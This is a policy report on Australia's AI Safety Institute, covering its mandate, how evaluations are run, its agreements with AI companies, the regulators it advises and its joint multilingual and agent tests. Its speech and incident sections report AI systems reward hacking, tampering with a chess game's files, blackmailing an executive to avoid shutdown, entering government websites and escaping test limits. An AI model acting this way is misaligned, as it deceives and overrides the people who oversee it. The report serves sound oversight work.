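On 15 July 2026 Albanese announced an Office of AI within the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) had reported the plan that morning. The office is to coordinate the government's response to the opportunities and problems of AI, according to The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026). iTnews' *Australia to establish government AI office* described its purpose as coordinating regulation.

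Albanese said that different departments had been dealing with AI one issue at a time and that the office would produce a consistent response (白, 2026, *澳大利亚政府成立AI办公室*, in China's *Global Times*). Albanese gave no details about funding, tax incentives, consumer rules or workers' rights. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, replied that creating more jobs in the prime minister's own office did not answer how Australia could use AI to raise incomes.

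This coordination work was the main thing that moved to the prime minister's department. The industry department had led much of it until then, and had written both the guardrails proposal and the National AI Plan. The 2024 budget had included $15.7 million over two years to coordinate AI policy and regulation, according to InnovationAus. The institute stayed in the industry department, as Ayres had told senators the month before that it would.

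The prime minister's department is better placed to settle disagreements between ministers. If the industry department wants a new data centre and the energy department doubts the grid can support it, neither can overrule the other, but the prime minister's officials can bring the dispute to him. These officials are also less closely tied to the companies the industry department is trying to attract.

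The change could help or hurt the institute. Conroy's staff can now take their findings to another part of government if the industry department is slow to act on them. But the people who test models work in a different department from those who coordinate the rules, and a technical warning can easily lose urgency as it passes between them. The Office of AI is no more independent than the institute, since it answers to the prime minister. In November, Albanese proposed a regulator, which the Associated Press reported would cover all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. It would be the first of the three bodies to be backed by an Act of Parliament.

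## The institute's mandate and its access to frontier models

The institute's mandate comes from a media release, a chapter of the National AI Plan and its own web page, rather than from an Act of Parliament.

In November 2025 the Australian Government said the institute would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. In the plan a week later, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources tasked the institute with monitoring, testing and sharing information on AI's capabilities, risks and harms. By June 2026 the Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* page listed three goals: to test new models and applications, to support the regulators and agencies that respond to harms, and to shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests.

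That page doesn't mention the ministers' promise about making sure AI companies comply with the law, which had led one law firm to call the institute a watchdog. The institute describes itself there as a source of technical advice with its own specialists, and it names two technical partners: the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which is the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, and CSIRO.

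### Upstream and downstream work

The plan asks the institute to study both upstream risks and downstream harms. Upstream work would include measuring a model's ability to find a flaw in a hospital's booking software and write a program to exploit it. Downstream work would include finding out how often criminals use the model to shut down hospitals' computers, causing patients to miss operations, and who could prevent this.

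Access to frontier models matters most for upstream work. Researchers doing that work need the model, a lot of computing power and some knowledge of hacking, but they don't need anyone to have been harmed. For downstream work, the institute could often manage without the model, but it needs hospitals, police and regulators to report what has happened.

Outsiders find it especially hard to study how a developer trained a model. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech given in Sydney in July 2026, the assistant minister, Charlton, described a system that OpenAI researchers had trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. The researchers rewarded it with points, and it scored more by circling a lagoon and hitting targets than by finishing the race. Any spectator could see the boat going in circles, but only someone who knew what the researchers had rewarded could explain why. Similarly, an ordinary customer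 of an AI company can see what a model does but generally can't see how it was trained.

In the speech, Charlton divided AI safety differently, into two "horizons". The near one covers familiar harms, such as unsafe chatbots for children or automated welfare decisions that nobody can explain. The far one covers new dangers from frontier AI, including help with biological weapons and systems that pursue goals their developers never intended. The two horizons don't correspond to downstream and upstream. A chatbot that makes a lonely teenager dependent on it does near-term harm, but part of the cause may lie upstream, in how its developer trained it to keep people talking.

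### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, the institute might test whether a new model could break into a government network without human help.

The institute has more control over choosing the risk than over any other step. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised for a head of research and testing to assess risks including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, stronger cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and attempts to influence what people believe. A small staff cannot test for all of these every time a company releases a model. ASD already helps defend government networks, so it could suggest which kinds of attack matter most for the break-in test.

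The institute's access to a model depends largely on the developer. With an ordinary account, the institute can test the product that everyone else uses, including its safety filters. But if the model refuses to attack a network, the testers learn only that it refused that request, and a criminal might find wording that works. To measure the model's underlying ability, testers usually want a version without the refusals, which only the developer can supply.

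If the institute tests a model a month before release, the developer can still strengthen the filters or delay the launch, and ASD can warn the operators of power grids and hospitals. If the institute has to wait for the release, attackers get the model on the same day. The institute doesn't need the developer's help to test openly released models, because it can download them and run them on its own computers for as long as it likes, but it still has to wait for the developer to release them.

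The institute would run the test by setting up a practice network, giving the model a goal and some tools, and recording how far it got. Its own specialists could do this, with help from ASD on realistic attacks and from CSIRO on research methods. The government relied on CSIRO for this sort of work before the institute existed. In *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, first published in February 2025, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources credited researchers at Data61, CSIRO's data science arm, with helping in an international exercise.

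The testers also have to keep the model inside the practice network. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that AI agents had taken consequential actions over the summer that their operators did not intend. The cases came from OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and the British AI Security Institute itself. An inexperienced institute with access to a very capable model could therefore cause the kind of accident it is trying to prevent.

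The results are hard to interpret. If the model fails to break in 20 times, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. The developer usually knows best how to get good work out of its own model, so the institute may need its help again. But the developer also benefits if the model is found harmless, so the institute can't simply accept its explanation of the failures.

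The institute has contributed to international advice on part of this problem. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes guidance on tests that a computer runs and scores. Under the guidance, evaluators should define what a test measures, choose existing tests that suit the purpose, adjust prompts and settings so that the model has a fair chance, and record every choice so that others can repeat the work. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results. It also does not cover tests of agents, so it would help little with the break-in example.

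Evaluators often use a second AI model to score a model's answers because reading thousands of them takes people too long. The British AI Security Institute published results from a joint exercise in which two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time on whether an agent had behaved safely. If human reviewers found 10 unsafe runs out of 100, a judge that disagreed with them on 23 runs would count between 13 and 33 unsafe runs, depending on which runs they disagreed on. Australia's institute would need people to check the scores before it told a minister that a model was dangerous.

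Finally, the institute has to report its findings to somebody who can act on them. This can be Ayres, a regulator or the developer, but the institute cannot order any of them to do anything. ASD already advises businesses and government agencies on cyber risks. ASD (2026) updated its advice on frontier models on 30 April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. It cited a test by the British institute as independent evidence of what Mythos could do. The industry department had expected the Australian institute's own testing to be working by 30 April.

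### What the institute has tested and published

Charlton told the forum that the institute was "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI", testing the world's most powerful models, and that it had begun doing so in its first month of operations. He did not name any models, describe a test or give a result. He also said the institute was working "with technical partners", but did not explain how much of the testing it did itself.

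Charlton's examples of misbehaving AI came from other people's research. Besides the boat race, he described a model that was losing to a strong chess program and hacked the files that stored the positions of the pieces. He also described a company's stress test in which an AI agent learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The agent blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials. Charlton pointed out that the researchers had deliberately set up this situation and that nobody had seen such blackmail outside a simulation.

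These examples help the case for voluntary disclosure, since AI companies published at least the blackmail result themselves. But Charlton also argued that the time to get ahead of such behaviour was while it was "still confined to the testing lab". He evidently didn't know that an OpenAI agent had already got into the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, a few weeks before he spoke. OpenAI did not tell the government until September.

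The institute's first publication, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described it, was *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), released on 10 August 2026. The paper is about what can go wrong when AI agents deal with one another, and is not a test of a model. The department commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation.

Gradient's starting point is that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily a safe group. In one experiment it described, several agents shared a set of files. One agent made up a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and become corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, even though people kept telling them there had never been a list.

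Gradient sorted such problems by who controls the agents. An organisation that controls all of them, as in the contact list example, can make them exchange information in fixed formats, use several different models, or return to an earlier saved state. When several organisations control the agents, their interests can conflict. For example, two shops' pricing agents could each raise a price by a dollar, detect that the other had done the same, and keep raising prices without communicating. On the open internet, nobody is in charge, and an agent may deal with unidentified parties.

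The report is useful for deciding what to test, and it shows a limit of voluntary access to models. Even if Anthropic or OpenAI gave the institute everything it asked for, its staff could miss the pricing problem by testing each agent alone. They would also need information from the shops.

The institute is also helping CSIRO study how people can oversee and check very capable AI systems. British partners are involved, and Charlton expected results later in 2026. Two international testing reports on the department's website, including *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), predate the institute and cover earlier Australian work.

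By August 2026, the institute had published no evaluation of a named frontier model, and it appears to have published none since. It may have tested models without publishing the results. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals, and a developer may share an unreleased model only if testers agree not to discuss it. But the institute could still say which released models it had tested, for which risks, and whether it had found anything serious. Until it does, nobody outside government can tell whether Charlton was describing a substantial testing program or a few early trials.

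Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested frontier systems since November 2023, shows what a testing program can make public. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* describes the institute's first public report as drawing on two years of that work. Narayan later cited its finding that, since late 2024, the length of the longest hacking and other cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably finish had been doubling every five months, or growing about fivefold a year. The newest models were ahead of that trend. An Australian minister could use a figure like this to decide how urgently to replace old government computer systems.

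### The agreements with AI companies

The government has signed public memorandums of understanding with two companies, and both documents mention working with the institute. A memorandum of understanding normally sets out what the parties intend to do but gives neither side a right to enforce it.

Ayres and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the first agreement on 1 April 2026. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), the company agreed to "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies including the institute, to help both sides better understand new capabilities and risks. Anthropic also said it would explore safety research with Australian universities. The rest is mostly about other subjects, such as energy, data centres, startups and AI's effect on the economy.

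Anthropic promised more in its own announcement than in the memorandum, saying it would share findings on its models' capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The terms "findings" and "joint evaluations" do not appear in the memorandum. Anthropic might be embarrassed to break a public promise, but it still decides which findings to share and when.

The second agreement, with Microsoft, followed on 23 April and is more specific about research. Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026), the company will discuss methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities with the institute. It also intends to work with the institute on people's emotional dependence on companion chatbots, especially among young people. This could help the institute with downstream harms,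 since Microsoft can study how people use its products over time, which an outside tester mostly can't. However, the commitment to discuss evaluation methods does not itself give the institute access to Microsoft's models.

Neither company promised access to a model before release. Each memorandum states that it is "not intended to have legal effect" and does not commit either side to future arrangements. If Anthropic cancelled a joint test, the institute could not go to court. The government did not promise much either, and ruled out special treatment for the companies in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions.

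Both agreements allow for separate arrangements, so the institute may have obtained early access in some other way. Charlton told the forum that the institute's work was under way "while models are still in the lab". He could have meant that it tests models before release, or equally that the worst behaviour had so far appeared only in experiments.

According to Australian Manufacturing's *Australian gov’t signs AI agreement with Microsoft under national plan*, the government described the April agreement as the second under the plan. Microsoft signed another memorandum in June, this time with the home affairs minister, Tony Burke. GovTech Review's *Microsoft signs MOU with government on cybersecurity and infrastructure* (2026) reported that the June memorandum covered cloud computing, cyber security and critical infrastructure.

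Godde reports in *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer* that OpenAI signed a similar agreement with the state of South Australia in August. But neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have one with the federal government, to which the institute belongs. The institute therefore seems to have had no public agreement with the company behind the Medicare incident. An agreement like Anthropic's might not have made much difference, because it contains no duty to report accidents and no deadline for sharing anything.

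### Whether cooperation is enough

The best argument for voluntary access is that developers know more about their models than anyone else, and much of what they know isn't written down. A law can require a company to hand over a test report, but it is harder to require engineers to mention odd behaviour they noticed in a model, or to spend an afternoon helping government testers fix their setup. Companies may also speak more freely to an institute that can't fine them.

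The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the review of the OpenAI incident by the prime minister's department (PM&C), partly supports this view. It found that developers have the "greatest visibility" of their models' behaviour and risks. It called for cooperation with industry to be central to managing AI, as it already is in Australian cyber security. It recommended technical collaboration and suggested exploring staff exchanges with AI companies. An official who spends six months in a developer's testing team could learn things that no formal request would uncover.

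Britain's experience also counts in favour of cooperation, since its institute built up years of test results with companies that gave it access voluntarily. The companies had reasons to help. Government experts can find flaws that company staff have missed, and some know things about weapons or espionage that a private company can't easily learn. Australia's institute has less to offer in return now, but this could change as it gains skills.

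Compulsion also has a practical weakness, because most frontier developers are foreign and Australia is a small part of their market. If Australia demanded much more than other countries, a company might release its models there late or not at all. Many of the risks would still remain, because a criminal overseas could use those models against an Australian hospital.

Relying on cooperation lets the company decide what the institute sees. It can offer one model and not another, allow three days of testing instead of three weeks, or provide a version that differs from the one it later sells. The institute may not know what to ask for. *Second key update*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of an international scientific report, notes that 12 companies published frontier safety frameworks in 2025 but that outsiders found these commitments "difficult to verify".

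The June incident is a harder case for defenders of voluntary access. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the company's models entered Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation. Even with excellent access to every model OpenAI was about to release, the institute could have known nothing about this, because the models were still inside the company. Only OpenAI could have told the government promptly, and it did not.

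Testing and incident reporting should therefore be judged separately. Cooperation can work well for testing, because the company and the institute both gain from finding a flaw before customers do. Companies have less incentive to report incidents, since a report invites bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, and the government may never find out if they keep quiet. PM&C seems to have recognised this, as it wanted cooperation "underpinned by requirements" to share information and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines.

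British ministers face the same issue, even though Britain's institute has good access to frontier models. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data.

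The institute could help settle the dispute by publishing a record of its access to models. Every six months, it could report how many models it had asked to test, how many it had received before release, how long it had them and whether the developer had removed the safety filters. The case for compulsory access would be weak if companies agreed to nine requests out of ten and usually allowed several weeks for testing, but strong if they mostly offered the public version on the day of release. The institute could publish this record without revealing dangerous test results.

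Incident reporting is harder to judge because nobody can count the incidents that companies don't disclose. A reporting law would provide some evidence. If companies reported many more incidents once they faced penalties for not reporting, the voluntary system had probably been missing them, though a few extra reports might just reflect a broader definition of an incident.

The government's November proposal might make both comparisons possible. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, it would require developers to report incidents and have third parties evaluate their models. The proposal would be less useful to the institute if developers could hire private evaluators and keep the full results confidential, because the institute would still have to ask for them.

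## How the institute works with existing regulators

Each regulator that the institute advises enforces particular Acts, so the kind of harm an AI system causes largely determines which regulator can respond.

### Who enforces what

| Regulator | Main law | AI harms it can deal with | An AI-related action or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) | Competition and Consumer Act 2010, which contains the Australian Consumer Law | False claims to customers, unfair contracts, unsafe products | Sued Microsoft in October 2025 over how it presented a price rise for software that now included its Copilot assistant |
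| Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) | Privacy Act 1988 | Misuse of personal information, including in training AI | Found in September 2025 that Kmart had breached privacy law by using facial recognition on shoppers |
| eSafety Commissioner | Online Safety Act 2021 | Online abuse, sexual deepfakes, material harmful to children | Industry codes in force since March 2026 restrict what AI companion chatbots can show children |
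| Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) | Corporations Act 2001 and ASIC Act 2001 | Misleading or unfair financial services | Reviewed how 23 financial firms governed their use of AI, in October 2024 |
| Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) | Banking, insurance and superannuation Acts | Failures of AI systems that banks, insurers and super funds depend on | A standard on operational risk, in force since July 2025, applies to AI as it does to other systems |
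| Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) | Therapeutic Goods Act 1989 | Faulty medical software, such as a program that misses tumours | Published a review of its rules for AI in medical software in 2025 |
| Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) | Broadcasting, telecommunications and spam Acts | AI-written spam, scam calls and some broadcasts | Joined three other regulators in a submission on the mandatory guardrails in 2024 |

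Most of these actions and rules apply general law to companies that use AI. In the Microsoft case, for example, the ACCC alleged that the company had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from its customers, which would be just as misleading if the new feature had not involved AI.

The table leaves out discrimination. The Australian Human Rights Commission handles complaints about it but cannot fine anyone, so a rejected job applicant who can't settle her complaint has to go to court herself.

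### What the institute can tell regulators

The Australian AI Safety Institute promises regulators "technical information and insights", and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources expects regulators to report any gaps in the law to the institute.

Suppose the institute tests a companion chatbot by posing as a 14-year-old, and the chatbot describes ways to self-harm in 12 of 100 conversations. The institute could send the transcripts to the eSafety Commissioner and explain why the filters failed, which a lawyer investigating a complaint might struggle to work out. The commissioner could then demand information from the company and decide whether it had broken the codes.

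But the commissioner wouldn't have to do any of this, because regulators have no legal duty to follow the institute's advice or even reply to it. They also have their own priorities. The ACCC's priorities for 2025–26 included businesses that break consumer law online, so it might take up a warning about a misleading chatbot fairly quickly, while a warning outside its priorities could wait.

It makes sense to leave the decision to the regulators, because if the institute could tell the ACCC whom to sue, the industry minister could have some influence over cases against companies he is trying to attract to Australia. But a regulator can ignore a good warning without anybody outside government finding out, and the institute's follow-up team can only ask regulators what they did.

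Confidentiality could also limit what the institute and regulators tell each other. A developer may share a model on condition that the institute keeps the results private, and regulators often can't pass on what they learn in an investigation. Even a result that the institute can share doesn't prove a breach. To win in court, the ACCC would have to show what a company's chatbot told real customers, and the institute may have tested a different version.

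The institute has no power to enforce the law. That is the regulators' job, but some news reports gave it to the institute. *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* (Dudley-Nicholson) called it a "national watchdog" that would make sure businesses did not break the rules, and Pollock (2025) made the same claim in the headline *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*. Both were following the ministers' loosely worded media release. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions was more accurate when he told Pollock that the institute was a "vital tool for all regulators".

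The institute may still influence companies indirectly. Bird & Bird told clients that the institute's guidance was likely to affect what counts as good practice in contracts with AI suppliers. A supplier that ignored the guidance might find it harder to persuade a court that it had taken due care.

### The forums that join the regulators

One AI product can fall under several regulators. If a companion chatbot shows a child harmful material, that is a matter for eSafety, and if it stores the child's private messages insecurely, that is a matter for the OAIC. The ACCC can act if the chatbot's maker falsely advertises it as a qualified counsellor, and the TGA may have to decide whether it is a medical device if the maker claims it treats depression.

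The ACCC, ACMA, the OAIC and eSafety formed the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) in March 2022 to share information and coordinate their work. The eSafety Commissioner (2024) noted that the four had written a joint submission on the mandatory guardrails, in addition to eSafety's own. ASIC and APRA already meet with the Treasury and the Reserve Bank through the Council of Financial Regulators.

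The institute could reach four regulators at once by briefing DP-REG, and they could agree on who should take the lead. But the TGA belongs to neither forum, and membership doesn't give a regulator the other members' powers, or any power to act against a developer if no member already has it.

### What the legal reviews found

The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) found the law "generally well adapted" to the risks of AI products. Most respondents supported the existing framework, partly because its broad standards can apply to new technology.

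However, consumer law gives buyers different guarantees for goods and services, and it can be hard to tell which an AI product is. In 2016 a court treated software that the games company Valve sold by download as goods, but a chatbot that people use through a website may well be a service. Consumers can use the law's special right to sue a manufacturer over a safety defect only if the product counts as goods.

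Treasury suggested clarifying the definitions of "goods" and "manufacturer". It also thought one of the manufacturers' defences might need amending. Under that defence, a manufacturer isn't liable for a safety defect that did not exist when it supplied the product. The defence makes sense for a kettle, which the maker no longer controls after selling it, but the maker of a smart fridge could introduce a dangerous fault through a software update years later.

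Treasury rejected more ambitious changes. Some submissions wanted the ACCC to have new powers, perhaps modelled on eSafety's removal notices, because an AI system can break the law many times in a short period. Treasury found no evidence that AI made new powers necessary. However, when it announced the results, it promised that the government would keep reviewing consumer law as AI agents developed (Australian Treasury, 2025).

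By July 2026 ministers were again considering changes. Wells, Rishworth and colleagues said in *AI Consumer safety priorities* that the government would examine ways to deal with surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses data about a customer to set her price, and with AI agents that shop for people.

The Australian Department of Health reviewed the Acts it administers, most of which deal with matters such as Medicare payments and health records. Its *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) found that these Acts probably needed only minor amendments. For instance, some secrecy offences apply only when a person discloses or receives information, so they might not cover a clerk who pasted patients' records into an AI model.

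The department was more worried about health products that the TGA doesn't regulate. It gave the example of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes. A scribe that left out a patient's allergy could do serious harm, but one that only takes notes doesn't need approval before doctors use it. The department thought economy-wide guardrails could help fill this gap by requiring checks before and after such products go on sale. It finished its report in March 2025, and nine months later the government set the guardrails aside. The review therefore gives less support to relying on existing laws than its call for minor amendments suggests.

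Parliament has already made some changes to privacy law. An Act of December 2024 requires organisations to be more open about automated decisions that use personal information. The attorney-general released a draft of further changes in 2026, with comments due by 18 September. In *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age*, Rowland described a "fair and reasonable" test for how companies use personal information, a right to have large digital platforms erase it, stronger consent rules and limits on trading personal information.

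These changes could restrict the data that developers use to train AI. But the Australian Department of Health pointed out that privacy law sets no minimum testing standards for AI models, and none of the measures Rowland listed would add any.

The government went further on online safety. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined a bill that would give online services a duty of care and require them to assess risks. The bill would also allow removal notices for fake nude images and increase penalties. The House of Representatives had already amended it when the committee reported in November.

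The bill shares the guardrails' main idea, that a company should look for dangers before anybody gets hurt. Wells and colleagues said the duty would require AI companies to build safety into their products. But the bill mainly covers harmful material and conduct online, so it would do little about a biased hiring tool.

### An illustration: a chatbot that misleads customers

Suppose an electrical retailer's chatbot tells a customer that she can return an $1,800 fridge within 60 days if she doesn't like it. The retailer's real limit is 14 days, and it refuses her a refund when she tries to return the fridge after 30.

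Consumer law clearly applies when a retailer's AI system makes up a policy. A business can break the rule against misleading conduct even if it acted honestly and reasonably, so the retailer can't avoid liability by blaming the software. The Australian Treasury saw no reason to relax the rule for AI "hallucinations", which are false statements that AI systems present as fact.

The customer could complain to her state's consumer agency or take the retailer to a tribunal. If the chatbot had misled thousands of people, the ACCC could ask a court to stop the conduct and penalise the retailer. If the business were a bank, ASIC would enforce similar rules.

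The retailer may be able to recover its losses from the company that supplied the chatbot. Treasury gave the example of a small business that pays $1,000 a month for a chatbot. Business purchases under $100,000 usually carry consumer guarantees, so the business could seek a remedy from its supplier if the chatbot was not fit for purpose. The customer doesn't need to know who built the software, because she deals only with the retailer.

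It is harder to say when a chatbot misleads people by leaving something out. The retailer's chatbot might recommend a fridge without mentioning that another shop sells it for $200 less. In Treasury's view this is not necessarily misleading, since businesses don't have to advertise their competitors' prices. But it may be if the retailer lets customers think the chatbot compares prices at every shop.

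The main weaknesses are that claims can be hard to prove and court cases can take years. The customer needs a record of the conversation, and the chatbot may give the next person a different answer. The ACCC sued Trivago, a hotel comparison website, in 2018 because its ranking algorithm misled people about the cheapest rooms, and the court did not impose penalties until 2022. A faulty chatbot could mislead many people in that time, so the submissions asking for faster powers had a reasonable case, though a new Act for high-risk AI would not necessarily speed up the courts.

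The institute could help by testing how often such chatbots invent a returns policy, but the ACCC could win the case without those tests.

### An illustration: a dangerous model that has harmed no one

Suppose an overseas company offers Australians a new model that can break into a typical hospital's computer network with little human help. The company has described this ability accurately, and nobody has yet used the model against an Australian hospital.

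The ACCC has no false claim to pursue, though some consumer law powers apply before anyone is hurt. A minister can order a recall of consumer goods that may cause injury, and the Australian Treasury noted that the danger need not be imminent. But a model that people use over the internet may be a service, which the minister can't recall. If people can download the model, it may count as goods, but a recall won't retrieve the copies that criminals already have. Treasury expected ministers' recalls to be useful only in the most serious cases, because they take a lot of resources.

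The minister can also set mandatory safety standards, including tests that a product must pass. These standards apply to consumer goods and a few related services, such as installation and repair. The ACCC could ask a court for an injunction, but only if the company had broken consumer law or was about to. Treasury acknowledged that a risk to people's wellbeing does not necessarily mean a company has broken that law.

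The other regulators have even less power to act. Privacy law requires the hospital to protect its patients' records but doesn't require the developer to test the model. eSafety deals mainly with harmful online material. APRA can tell banks to strengthen their defences but doesn't regulate the developer or the hospital. Several agencies could help the likely victims prepare, but none has a clear duty to examine the model or a clear power to delay its release.

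The company's location makes enforcement harder, but the main obstacle is that the ACCC has to identify a law the company may have broken. According to Treasury, a 2022 change clarified that the ACCC can serve certain notices outside Australia, and the ACCC no longer needs a court's permission to serve a foreign company with the documents that start a case.

The institute could test the model if it got access, and could warn the minister, who could ask the company to wait. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the government would use its existing crisis arrangements for major AI incidents and would consider how to clarify each agency's role. Those arrangements are mostly for emergencies, and there is no emergency at this stage.

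Existing laws are therefore mostly enough when a business in Australia uses AI to mislead a customer, but not when a model has dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet used to cause harm. The government's November 2026 proposals are aimed at this second problem and, White reports, include compulsory risk assessments.

Many other cases fall in between, such as a companion chatbot that encourages a lonely man to hurt himself. The Competition and Consumer Act's definition of personal injury excludes mental harm unless it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness. Treasury thought people might still be able to claim compensation for lesser mental harm under the rules on unsafe goods, but nobody had tested this in court, so someone would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether the law is adequate.

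### What the regulators say they lack

DP-REG has acknowledged that no single regulator has all the knowledge it needs, and has said that regulating AI effectively takes cooperation because of the "need for complementary expertise". The institute can help because a small team of specialists can advise several agencies that could not each afford their own.

In January 2024, Joe Longo, then chair of ASIC, argued that existing laws might be able to punish companies that misused AI but fail to prevent the harm. The government had given much the same reason that month for considering mandatory guardrails.

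The ACCC has mainly asked for better powers over businesses it already regulates. In June 2025 it finished a five-year inquiry into digital platforms and recommended a series of reforms, and it also discussed emerging competition problems in generative AI, according to the law firm JWS (2025). Treasury was already working on penalties for businesses that fail to give customers the remedies consumer law requires. The ACCC expected the penalties to lead to more court decisions, which would clarify how the law applies to new products.

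Health officials can tell the institute about the regulatory gap for AI medical scribes, because they know which products the TGA doesn't cover. No regulator is responsible for AI models that can hack into hospital computer systems, so the institute would probably have to find that gap itself.

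## Australia's part in the international network of institutes

The institute belongs to an international network whose other members study the same kinds of systems, so it does not have to look for dangerous models alone. Australian researchers took part in the network's tests before the institute existed.

### What Australia agreed to in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the leaders of ten countries, including Australia, and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. In the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they commended efforts to create or expand public institutions such as AI safety institutes, and stated a "shared ambition" to develop a network. They listed steps that cooperation "may include", such as joint tests and sharing information about models "as appropriate".

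The leaders attached this statement to an equally cautious declaration. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), they supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand institutes, research programmes or other relevant institutions, so a government could honour this part of the declaration by paying for university research.

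Australia had not, strictly speaking, promised to create or expand an institute, though the campaigners behind the open letter of March 2025 read these texts as such a promise. Their complaint about the delay was stronger, because the government went 18 months without setting up the kind of body it was praising abroad.

### Joining without an institute

After the summit, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) said that Australia would join the network and that the department would coordinate its participation. Australia could join through a department because membership did not require an institute. The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by Canada's industry department, ISED, the members described themselves as institutes and "government mandated offices".

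Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but were not among the first members, while Kenya, which had not signed, took the last place, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, an American think tank.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources represented Australia when the network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025. By then Australia and Canada had jointly led work on a research agenda for managing the risks of AI-generated content.

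Australia therefore lost less influence through the delay than the critics feared, but the government was left with few testing staff of its own. For the joint tests, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources drew on researchers from CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute, the UNSW AI Institute and two companies, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs. They learned how to run an international test, but they worked for other organisations, so the government couldn't count on keeping their knowledge.

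### The joint tests

Australia contributed to two large testing exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow safety rules as well in other languages as in English. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in two strands. The network had first released the results in 2025.

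| | Languages | Agents: leaks and fraud | Agents: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore | Singapore | Britain |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open | One large closed model and one smaller open one | Two open models |
| Size of the test | Up to 699 prompts in each of 10 languages | 156 tasks in each of 9 languages | 119 challenges, with 10 attempts at each |
| Who judged the results | One AI model and human reviewers | Two AI models and human reviewers | Agents had to find a hidden string of text |

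The department credits Japan and Britain as well as Singapore with leading the languages exercise, though Vij and colleagues name only Singapore.

### Safety rules in ten languages

The prompts in the languages exercise covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15% of those in English. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts, to which at least one of them gave an acceptable answer only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

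English was not always safest. On privacy, it trailed the best other language by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

The AI judge was less reliable than the human reviewers and disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese answers. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and suggested getting legal advice. The judge accepted this, but the human reviewer thought the model was helping someone test another person's DNA.

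Australia, with technical help from Data61, handled Mandarin, the most common language in Australian homes after English. It also ran the Mandarin test separately in a slightly different computing environment to see whether this changed the results. The Australian reviewers found that the models resisted jailbreaking in only about two thirds of cases. In another test, both models objected to taking revenge on drug buyers who hadn't paid, but neither mentioned that selling the drugs was illegal.

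Some of the differences between languages came from the reviewers. When a model repeated a password that was already in the prompt, the Mandarin reviewer counted the attack as a success and the English reviewer did not. But Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches with English to real differences in what the models wrote.

Translation also caused problems, as when a request to "forge" someone's handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds much more innocent. The exercise covered only two models, with a single run for each language and few reviewers for most languages. Its results are less useful for ranking languages than for showing that safety in English doesn't guarantee safety in other languages.

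### Agents that leak, cheat and hack

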